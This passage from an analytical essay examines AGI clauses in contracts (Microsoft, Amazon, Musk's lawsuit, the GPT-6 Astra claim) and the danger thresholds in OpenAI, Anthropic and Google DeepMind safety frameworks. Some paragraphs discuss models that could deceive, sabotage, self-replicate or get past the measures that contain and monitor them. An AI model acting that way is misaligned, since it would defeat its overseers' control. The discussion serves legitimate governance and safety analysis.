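The Delaware case *Glaxo v. DRIT* is even closer to an AGI clause that ends payments. Glaxo owed royalties on a drug while a patent covered it, and the royalties stopped when Glaxo gave up the patent. A jury found that Glaxo had breached the duty of good faith, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the verdict in 2021 because the contract left Glaxo free to give up the patent. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could have declared AGI to stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, as long as its system met the definition.

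When a contract depends on one party's satisfaction, courts apply one of two tests, which the California Supreme Court explained in *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958). If the contract concerns something like a machine's performance, the court asks whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If it concerns taste or personal judgement, the party only has to be honest.

A court could review a board's decision that AGI has been reached under either of two standards. If the contract defines AGI by a success rate on paid work, which resembles a machine's performance, the court could ask whether a reasonable board would have reached the same conclusion. If the contract says only that the board "determines when we've attained AGI", the court might ask only whether the directors believed what they said. The second standard gives the board much more freedom. A drafter can avoid the uncertainty by stating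 in the contract which standard applies.

A challenger would therefore look for signs that the board had chosen its evidence to suit the answer it wanted. Suppose the board had always judged models by their ARC-AGI-3 scores on the standard harness, then switched to the adapted harness in the month when a declaration would save the most money. GPT-6 Astra's score would jump from under 70% to 99.9%. The board might be able to defend the switch alone, but an internal memo about the savings would make that much harder.

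### How far courts defer to experts

In expert determination, a named person or panel makes the decision instead of the parties. This differs from arbitration, in which the arbitrator acts like a private judge and can settle a whole dispute, including questions of law. An expert usually answers one question of fact, such as the value of a company's inventory. The Delaware Court of Chancery set out this distinction in *Penton v. Informa* (2018). Unless the contract gives the expert wider powers, a court decides what the contract means.

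How much a contract lets an outside expert decide can affect billions of dollars. In *Chicago Bridge v. Westinghouse* (2017), Westinghouse had bought a nuclear construction business and claimed that the seller owed it more than $2 billion. The contract sent disputes about a final price adjustment to an independent auditor. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the auditor could review changes in the accounts that occurred before the sale closed, but not Westinghouse's much larger complaint that the seller's past accounting was wrong.

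An AGI panel could run into the same limit. It might find that a system outperforms professionals at 60 of 100 types of work, and that those 60 types account for 35% of wages. A court would be unlikely to reopen these factual findings. But whether "most" refers to types of work or to wages is a question about what the contract means. If the panel chose one, the losing party could argue that the panel had exceeded its authority.

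In English law, an expert's decision binds the parties even if the expert answered the right question in the wrong way, but it has no effect if the expert answered the wrong question (*Nikko Hotels v. MEPC*, 1991). Courts can also set a decision aside for fraud. If a panel misjudged how well an AI edits video, its decision would therefore still bind the parties, but if it tested a different model from the one OpenAI had declared to be AGI, it would have answered the wrong question and its decision would have no effect.

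A panel's verdict on AGI may be harder to challenge in California, because the state's arbitration statute also covers appraisals and valuations. Under *Moncharsh v. Heily & Blase* (1992), California courts generally don't correct an arbitrator's mistakes, even about the law.

Contracts often let each party appoint one expert and have those two choose a third, who casts the deciding vote if the first two each side with the party that appointed them. If the system's abilities are uneven, the third expert's background could decide the outcome. A mathematician might be impressed by a score of 98% on very hard problems, while a labour economist would want to know how many jobs the system can finish. A contract can reduce this risk by naming the tests and the pass mark and stating whether the panel may interpret the definition.

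### Musk asks a court to declare GPT-4 AGI

Only one lawsuit has directly asked a judge to declare that a named model is AGI. On February 29, 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court. He asked for a ruling that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He wanted the same ruling for Q*, a model that OpenAI was reportedly developing.

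Musk relied on GPT-4's best results. It had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and 77% on an exam for advanced sommeliers. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI.

Microsoft could have used the same quotation in its defence, since an incomplete version of AGI is arguably not AGI. Musk also argued that GPT-4 surpassed humans on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", but the Microsoft contract, which was still confidential, required "most economically valuable work" and a highly autonomous system. GPT-4 could pass a bar exam but couldn't run a law practice. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave it only 27 out of 100. They used a different standard from the contract's, but the low score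 shows how much exam results can leave out.

The argument about Q* was even weaker, because a judge would have had to classify a model that Musk couldn't describe. In his filing, he admitted that it was unclear what Q* was and suggested only that it might be AGI "now or in the future".

Musk was also not a party to Microsoft's licence, and people outside a contract can usually enforce it only if the parties meant to give them that right. He tried to get round this by relying on a "Founding Agreement", under which he said OpenAI had promised to develop AGI for humanity's benefit and keep its technology open. He had no single signed contract containing this agreement, and cited emails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation as evidence of it.

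No court ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk withdrew the state case in June 2024 and sued again in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). The dispute then moved towards OpenAI's finances and structure. The *First Amended Complaint* in the federal case lists OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company as the first reason for the new filing.

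When the case went to trial in spring 2026, the jury had to consider claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and asked the court to undo OpenAI's profit-making structure, according to Fortune (2026). He also accused Microsoft of aiding the alleged breach of trust.

After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on May 18 and dismissed the claims, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to Michigan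 Public (2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed. Musk promised to appeal, PBS reported.

Musk's case against OpenAI shows two practical problems with letting courts decide whether AGI has been achieved. First, courts are slow. More than two years passed between Musk's first filing and the verdict, and by then OpenAI had released several generations of newer models. Second, the deadline for suing could pass while experts are still debating whether AGI has arrived. California generally allows four years to sue for breach of a written contract, and Delaware allows three. If nobody can say when AGI arrived, it may be unclear when that period began, and a company could lose its claim.

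### Amazon's undisclosed milestone

On February 27, 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion paid at first and $35 billion later. During the negotiations, The Information had reported, citing three people involved, that the later payment could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI.

Amazon's letter, available in a public filing, sets out three ways for the later payment to happen. Amazon could buy any part of the remaining shares whenever it liked. It had to buy all of them if OpenAI moved ahead with a stock market listing or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. The public copy omits the definition of that event, and the letter's heading describes the omitted information as "not material", even though the event could trigger a $35 billion payment.

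OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of a Mandatory Funding Event, and Amazon then had five business days to buy the shares, subject to other conditions. The visible text doesn't specify who decides whether the event has occurred. The event's definition, which is missing from that text, might name a panel or set a measurable target. If it doesn't, OpenAI would in effect make the first decision by sending the notice.

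If Amazon disputed the notice, OpenAI could sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery, where a judge would decide without a jury. The letter allows the court to order specific performance, which would require Amazon to buy the shares. A judge might therefore have had to decide whether OpenAI had built AGI, and the public might not have known that the case was about this.

The letter fixed the price at about $688 a share, so Amazon would have had a reason to dispute that OpenAI had reached the milestone only if the shares had become worth less than that. If they had lost 20% of their value, Amazon would have paid $35 billion for shares worth $28 billion, and it could have avoided the $7 billion loss by showing that OpenAI had not reached the milestone. If the shares had risen, Amazon would have wanted to buy them whether or not OpenAI had built AGI.

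Altman said OpenAI does no new deals that stop at AGI, and GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But the deal could include a payment that begins at AGI without contradicting either Altman's remark or The Information's report.

Amazon had paid the full amount by July 31, 2026. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon invested $13.7 billion of the later commitment in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after June 30. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for the payments.

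The split suggests that Amazon made at least the $13.7 billion payment by choice, because a Mandatory Funding Event would normally have required it to buy everything at once. This isn't certain, because the letter allows a partial purchase if the law prevents a full one. The final $21.3 billion could have been voluntary or mandatory. The listing route can't be ruled out, because the payment deadline depended on OpenAI's notice and public registration filing, and the listing itself could come later.

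OpenAI and Amazon may therefore have agreed in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI had reached AGI, but there is no public evidence that they did. A private milestone suits two companies that want to avoid publicity, but not others who need to know whether AGI has arrived, including OpenAI's other investors.

### September 2026: "I think we're there"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman told reporters he would let readers decide whether it was AGI, but added "I think we're there". Days earlier, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, though he also said it was "sort of" here or at least close, according to Information Age.

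When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). His answer is consistent with the end of the Microsoft clause. We can infer little from it about Amazon's milestone, because Amazon's obligation to invest had ended when it paid in full, about a month before the briefing.

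News reports tested the claim against different definitions. Constantin used "generally smarter than humans", a phrase OpenAI has also used. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, described an older OpenAI definition as covering "all economically valuable work", although the charter says "most". The charter wording is the best to use here because OpenAI once put it in a contract and, as the blog Tech Trenches points out, the wording is still in force.

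The best argument that Astra meets the charter's definition starts with its use of computers. Brockman said it could move through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed". Much paid work is done in ordinary software, which such a system can use without a special connection to each program. The charter refers to "humans" rather than the best experts, and its plural "systems" would let OpenAI count several copies of Astra working together. If "work" excludes physical labour, Astra's weak robotics score doesn't matter.

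OpenAI's own test, GDPval, also supports this side. In it, professionals compare AI output with work by people in their field, across 44 occupations. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2, a much older model than Astra, had matched or beaten the human work in about 71% of comparisons. Astra is stronger on most tests, so it would probably do at least as well.

But OpenAI left GDPval out of Astra's launch materials, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out. Companies often drop tests that their models have nearly mastered, which may explain the omission, but it is still odd for a company that defines AGI by economically valuable work. GPT-5.2's 71% also includes ties, while the charter requires a system to "outperform" people. GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, so they leave out much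 of the work of finding out what a client or manager wants.

The case against Astra is stronger when the test involves whole jobs. Astra did acceptable work on only 20.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and Epoch AI would have rejected or returned everything Astra produced on the staff tasks it tried. It is also doubtful that Astra is "highly autonomous" if a person has to find and fix its mistakes. Fried (2026) cautioned at the time, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, that it was unclear how well Astra could do advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors.

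On this evidence, Astra did not meet the charter's definition in September 2026. The freelance index alone isn't enough to settle the question, but Brockman's side must show that Astra does *most* valuable work better than people, and a high score on short, well-specified office tasks wouldn't show that. OpenAI would need results from longer jobs in many occupations, preferably weighted by wages.

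Some of the experts' objections were about other definitions. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things Astra couldn't. He is probably right, but a system could fail at a child's puzzle and still do most paid work better than adults. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the charter itself, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. That is a good argument against using the charter to define intelligence, but two companies could still use it in a contract if they agreed on how to measure value.

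If the October 2025 terms had still applied, Brockman's remark could have become evidence in a later dispute, even though it was not a formal declaration. American courts generally let a party use statements by its opponent's executives as evidence, but not statements by its own executives. Microsoft could have quoted Altman calling the term irrelevant, but OpenAI could not simply have relied on Brockman's opinion to prove that Astra was AGI.

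Investors now have more reason than Microsoft to care about such claims. Walsh suggested that AGI still matters to OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), investors can sue over an opinion in a share registration document if the company didn't believe it, or if omitting facts made the opinion misleading. Brockman made his claim in a press briefing, but if OpenAI repeated it in a registration document, it would be wise to mention the failed freelance projects too.

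### The charter's promise to help a rival

One AGI trigger is still public. It is the charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI and to help it instead. The charter doesn't name anyone to estimate the rival's chance of success within two years or to judge whether the rival is safe enough.

OpenAI would presumably decide for itself, and it has a strong incentive to say no, because saying yes would mean giving up its customers and helping a competitor. Refusing would be easy to defend when each company's models lead in different abilities. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was completing about twice as many freelance projects to a professional standard as GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic could present this as a lead in economically valuable work, while OpenAI could point to its lead in mathematics and on the adapted version of ARC-AGI-3.

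Brockman's claim gives OpenAI another way to avoid its promise to help a rival, which applies only if the rival gets close to AGI "before we do". If Astra is already AGI, no rival can get there first. If it isn't, OpenAI should be asking whether a competitor has a better-than-even chance of building AGI by late 2028. There is no sign that Brockman had this in mind, but a company can release itself from such a promise by declaring AGI early.

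A rival would have little chance of enforcing the promise in court. It has no contract with OpenAI, and the charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", wording that courts usually treat as an intention to negotiate. The rival could try promissory estoppel, a doctrine under which courts sometimes enforce a promise when someone has reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss, but it would have to show what it did because of the charter. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, would be better placed to ask whether OpenAI's nonprofit is keeping to its mission.

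Keeping the promise could also cause legal trouble, because regulators might see an agreement for one leading AI company to stop competing with another as an antitrust violation, whatever its safety benefits. To make the promise workable, OpenAI would need to settle that question with regulators in advance and name an outside body to judge its rivals. It would also need to commit to fixed dates for asking that body to decide, because otherwise it could avoid the duty by never raising the subject.

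## Setting danger thresholds in company safety frameworks

OpenAI's charter makes a promise that depends on AGI, but the company's rules for releasing its own models depend on particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company has since decided to rewrite, mentions AGI in its opening line as part of OpenAI's mission, then sets thresholds for these abilities. Other developers have mostly done the same. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published frameworks, and only Magic's "AGI Readiness Policy" has AGI in its title.

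These frameworks follow the any-domain rule, so a company must add safeguards once a model crosses the threshold for one danger, however weak it is elsewhere.

### The wording at three companies

OpenAI tracks three domains and sets two thresholds in each. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat, and it then needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards when it published the framework, so it must halt further development at Critical until it does.

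Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and one for AI research. A fourth covers AI systems that are in a position to sabotage something important. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

| Threshold | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
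| OpenAI, High | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the whole production cycle "without human intervention" | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or runs new kinds of attack given only a goal | Is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
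| Anthropic | Lower: can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Higher: can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind novel weapons | None | Could "fully substitute" for all research staff, or AI progress runs at "double the rate" |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with major attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | AI progress accelerates well beyond historical rates, or the model can replace any Google AI research team at similar cost |

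The same model could therefore require different safeguards at different companies. If a model could find and exploit software flaws by itself but was mediocre at everything else, OpenAI would have to add safeguards before releasing it. Anthropic's policy would not require any, because it has no threshold for cybersecurity.

For AI research, OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months, while Anthropic's requires only a doubling. But OpenAI would have to stop development at its threshold, whereas Anthropic plans to monitor its own research more closely, pursue ambitious security projects and publish reports. A company that promises more at a threshold has a reason to set it higher, so comparing the thresholds without their consequences would be a mistake.

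In April, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added earlier warning thresholds, called "tracked capability levels", in some domains. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the update, these levels trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but still below the critical level. This suits uneven models, which may have most of a dangerous ability long before they have all of it. Anthropic's policy says that earlier, more easily measured thresholds for AI research "may be sensible", but doesn't set any.

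### Rewriting the test for AI research

All three companies have a threshold for AI research because a developer that automates this research could reach every other dangerous ability much sooner. The threshold is very hard to word, and Anthropic has rewritten its version four times since adding it in October 2024.

The first rewrite, in March 2025, split the threshold into a lower level, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and a higher one, the ability to dramatically speed up AI progress. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that ruling it out took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the entire policy with version 3.0, in which the question for AI research was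 whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

This could mean either that AI doubles the pace at which AI systems improve or that it doubles the productivity of the researchers who improve them. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of improvement.

The two readings differ greatly, as an example in Anthropic's version 3.1 helps to show. Suppose developers triple their training compute each year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective. "Effective" compute then grows ninefold a year (3 × 3). Doubling that pace means fitting two years of growth into one, which is 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If compute itself still only triples, better algorithms must make each unit 27 times as effective (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year (3 × 3 × 3).

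Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to triple the pace of algorithmic progress. Researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If labour and compute matter equally and the compute for experiments stays the same, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times as much at the start, and perhaps ten times after several months, because good ideas become harder to find.

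In the same simple model, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of two. Since compute would grow no faster, overall progress would speed up by about 20%. So a reader who thought version 3.0 referred to productivity would have expected Anthropic to act when progress was about 20% faster, while Anthropic meant to act when it was 100% faster.

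The baseline was unclear too. Version 3.0 didn't specify which two years between 2018 and 2024 counted, and progress may have been faster in some years than in others. Version 3.1 dropped the dates and compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Nobody can observe that rate. Progress could also be twice as fast as that without being any faster than before. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because at threefold a year, a ninefold gain would take two years.

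Under version 3.4, this does not count. Progress must now also be double the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must seem "likely" that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could". Anthropic said it wants to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI keeps speeding up its own development, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

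| Version | Progress must be twice as fast as | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | Progress in 2018–2024 | Could mean researchers' productivity, and which two years count is unclear |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Expected progress without AI's help | Could count a year in which AI only offset a slowdown |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Both expected progress without AI's help and the fastest past pace without it | Still depends on an estimate of what would have happened without AI |

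The July rewrite made the threshold harder to reach. It took effect on July 8, and Anthropic's next risk report, which assessed its models as of a week later, found that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written after METR saw a private version of the report, accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

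The gap between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the error in any such estimate. A close result is also hard to trust when a company rewrites the threshold days before measuring itself against it. Still, there is no evidence that Anthropic raised the threshold to avoid crossing it, and its point about slowdowns is reasonable.

METR also published a broader investigation in November. As Cotra reads it, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

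On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet it. Both statements can be true, because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Counting expectations is sensible when benchmark results reflect research that finished months ago, but outsiders can't check a private forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to Zinner, the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models.

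### When a model can do nine steps out of ten

A model would also meet Anthropic's AI research threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. An uneven model could fall short of this for years. For example, a model that writes code and runs experiments superbly but can't tell which questions are worth pursuing couldn't replace the whole staff, but a few senior people could choose the questions and leave the rest to it. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but objected that Anthropic had overlooked substantial acceleration short of full automation. The doubling test is better here because it measures how fast research is going, whatever mix of people and AI does the work.

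Thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks can have the same gap when they require a model to carry out every step itself. Suppose an attack on a company's network takes ten steps. A model succeeds at each of the first nine 95% of the time but at the tenth only 2% of the time, perhaps because it has to deceive an employee over the phone. Working alone, it completes about 1% of attacks (0.95⁹ × 0.02). If a criminal takes over the last step and succeeds 90% of the time, the pair completes about 57% (0.95⁹ × 0.9). In both cases, the model would fall below a danger threshold that required it to complete attacks "end to end".

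An uplift threshold instead compares what people can do with and without the model. If the criminal has a 50% chance of completing each of the first nine steps without the model, the attack succeeds about 0.18% of the time. The success rate with the model is more than 300 times as high, so the danger would meet an uplift threshold even though the model can't finish an attack by itself.

OpenAI's High thresholds mostly avoid the end-to-end gap. The biology threshold concerns help to novices, so a person can do the steps that the model can't. A model can meet the cybersecurity threshold by automating either "end-to-end cyber operations" or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws, so it could qualify without being able to run a whole attack.

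The gap is wider at the Critical level. A model can reach that level in biology by completing the full production cycle "without human intervention", so a model that needs a laboratory technician for one awkward step would not qualify this way. A model can also qualify by helping an expert develop a novel threat. That would cover some models that still need human help, but not one that automates nine-tenths of the work on a known pathogen. OpenAI would probably still rate that model High and need safeguards before release, but it would not have to halt development.

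Anthropic moved towards end-to-end wording in May 2026, when it rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. A model now has to replace scarce expertise so well that a well-funded team could carry out the "end-to-end agent design and deployment" that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. But the rewrite lowered the required severity from potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to effects comparable to the pandemic's.

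"End-to-end" is less demanding here than in a test of full automation, because the team and the model work together. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, who could do many steps themselves. But if the model is weak only at a step that requires a leading specialist, the team would still have to recruit one. The model would then arguably stay below the threshold, even if it had replaced the specialists needed for every other step. The old wording would probably have covered this case, since doing most of the work is significant help.

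Anthropic says the change matches the danger more closely. "Significantly help" is vague, and a good search engine might meet that standard. One fix would be to count a model as crossing the threshold if it sharply reduces the number of specialists a team needs, even if the team still needs some.

A threshold defined by uplift needs a fixed baseline. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task with older tools, and each new model adds four percentage points, giving 9%, 13% and 17%. A company that acts only on a ten-point rise will never act if it compares each model with the one before. If it compares each model with the original 5%, it will act on the third, which is 12 points higher. OpenAI therefore measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures its novel-weapons threshold against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

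The wording must also specify who receives the help. Both companies set one threshold for helping people of limited skill make known weapons, and another for helping experts or well-resourced teams make novel ones. A model that helped trained biologists make a known agent much faster, but was too technical for novices to use, could meet neither threshold. The companies might reply that such experts can already make known agents, so the model adds little. That reply is less convincing if the model cuts years of work to weeks.

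### Untracked domains and dangerous combinations

An any-domain rule covers only the domains on the list. OpenAI can add a danger to its main list only if it can describe a plausible path to severe harm and measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be impossible with earlier tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria keep the list short, but they exclude damage that builds up slowly and can be reversed, as well as dangers that nobody has devised a good test for.

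OpenAI keeps a second list of five "Research Categories" for dangers that don't yet qualify. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, where the relevant knowledge is often classified, and a model's ability to survive and spread by itself. These categories have planned responses but no High or Critical thresholds. Persuasion is on neither list, though Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model that was extremely good at manipulating people but had no other dangerous skill could therefore reach a threshold in Google's framework but not in OpenAI's.

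Anthropic's thresholds leave out cybersecurity, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks a framework has to deal with them in practice. Anthropic does restrict dangerous cyber requests to its models, as it did with Fable 5.2, but the policy's thresholds don't require this, so Anthropic could loosen the restrictions without changing the thresholds.

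A framework can also list a domain without setting criteria for it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, because fast progress in any of them could upset the balance of power. But both ways of meeting the threshold concern AI research, and Anthropic's evaluations focus on that for now. The company argues that AI research is easier to assess and would probably speed up the other fields. That makes sense for a model that is strong at programming, but a model that is unusually strong at materials science could transform weapons research without meeting the threshold.

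Some risks arise only when a model combines abilities. Hackers could use a model that can break into computers but loses track of its task after an hour, and a model that can work unsupervised for weeks may be a useful office assistant. OpenAI warns that a model with both abilities might get past the technical barriers that contain and monitor it, which would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. Long-range autonomy is only a Research Category, so it can't trigger safeguards alone. Once a model is High or Critical in any tracked domain, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. A dangerous combination of abilities that each fall just short of a threshold would not trigger this requirement.

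Anthropic's threshold for sabotage deals with combinations more directly. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and deception. None of these features has to be extreme, as long as the system could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. A company can also cross this threshold by giving a model more access without improving it. Taking access into account is useful for uneven systems because a model with modest skills can do a lot of damage if it helps to train its successor or checks the evidence that the successor is safe.

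### Changing the commitment

A company that finds a threshold inconvenient can change its policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. The trust can't veto changes, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

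Some of the changes strengthened oversight, such as one in April 2026 that gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. Others removed requirements. In May 2025, Anthropic changed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the relevant harms were unlikely to occur this way.

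The largest change was to what Anthropic promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the stricter measures are among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

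Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can influence others to improve their practices. For instance, job candidates tell rival firms that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety measure, and the rivals then take an interest in it. He concedes that staying in the lead also speeds up AI development.

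Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations, which depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
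| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific commitment |

The last row is arguably the most dangerous situation, and there Anthropic leaves itself free to decide what to do. The first two commitments also require "clear" or "strong" evidence of how advanced or careful other companies are. Such evidence will be scarce if rivals are as secretive about their internal progress as Anthropic was with METR's findings, and without it neither commitment applies.

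Anthropic's two promises to delay, its strongest commitments, are also narrower than its thresholds. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the AI research threshold, so Anthropic has in effect replaced the any-domain rule with a single-domain one. A model that crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons but was poor at AI research would need stronger protections against misuse, but it would not trigger either promise.

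Unlike Anthropic's framework, OpenAI's applies its requirements by default whatever rivals do. But a section on "marginal risk" lets OpenAI relax them if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, and it must announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. This is better for the public than Anthropic's arrangement because the company bears the burden of proof when it wants to do less. The least careful developer can still lower the standard, however, because it is easy to have stronger protections than a rival with almost none.

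Anthropic once relied on a promise to stop, but now relies heavily on published arguments. Every three to six months it must publish a risk report that explains why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough. If the argument depends largely on the claim that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must also approve it. Outside reviewers can criticise a decision but not block it, and their review is required only if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

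The value of this system depends on whether criticism changes anything. METR's reviews show that the system can produce real public disagreement. But Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in its August report and still reaches the same conclusions. If the company had promised to stop at a threshold, any breach would at least have been obvious.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) takes a middle position. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. The paper welcomes the new risk reports but notes that they still rely mostly on the company's own account, and it raises the concern that other developers will use Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own commitments. The argument about honesty is persuasive for a long pause that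 would hand the lead to a careless rival. It is a weaker defence of the other changes, because competition doesn't stop a company from announcing a threshold change months ahead or letting an outside body decide whether it has crossed a threshold.

On November 30, 2026, three weeks after the filing about AI research, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company's safety policy lets it pause whenever it sees fit and sets no conditions for ending a pause. The pause also doesn't by itself stop Anthropic from using new models in its own research, where the acceleration it reported to investors takes place.

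## Judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold
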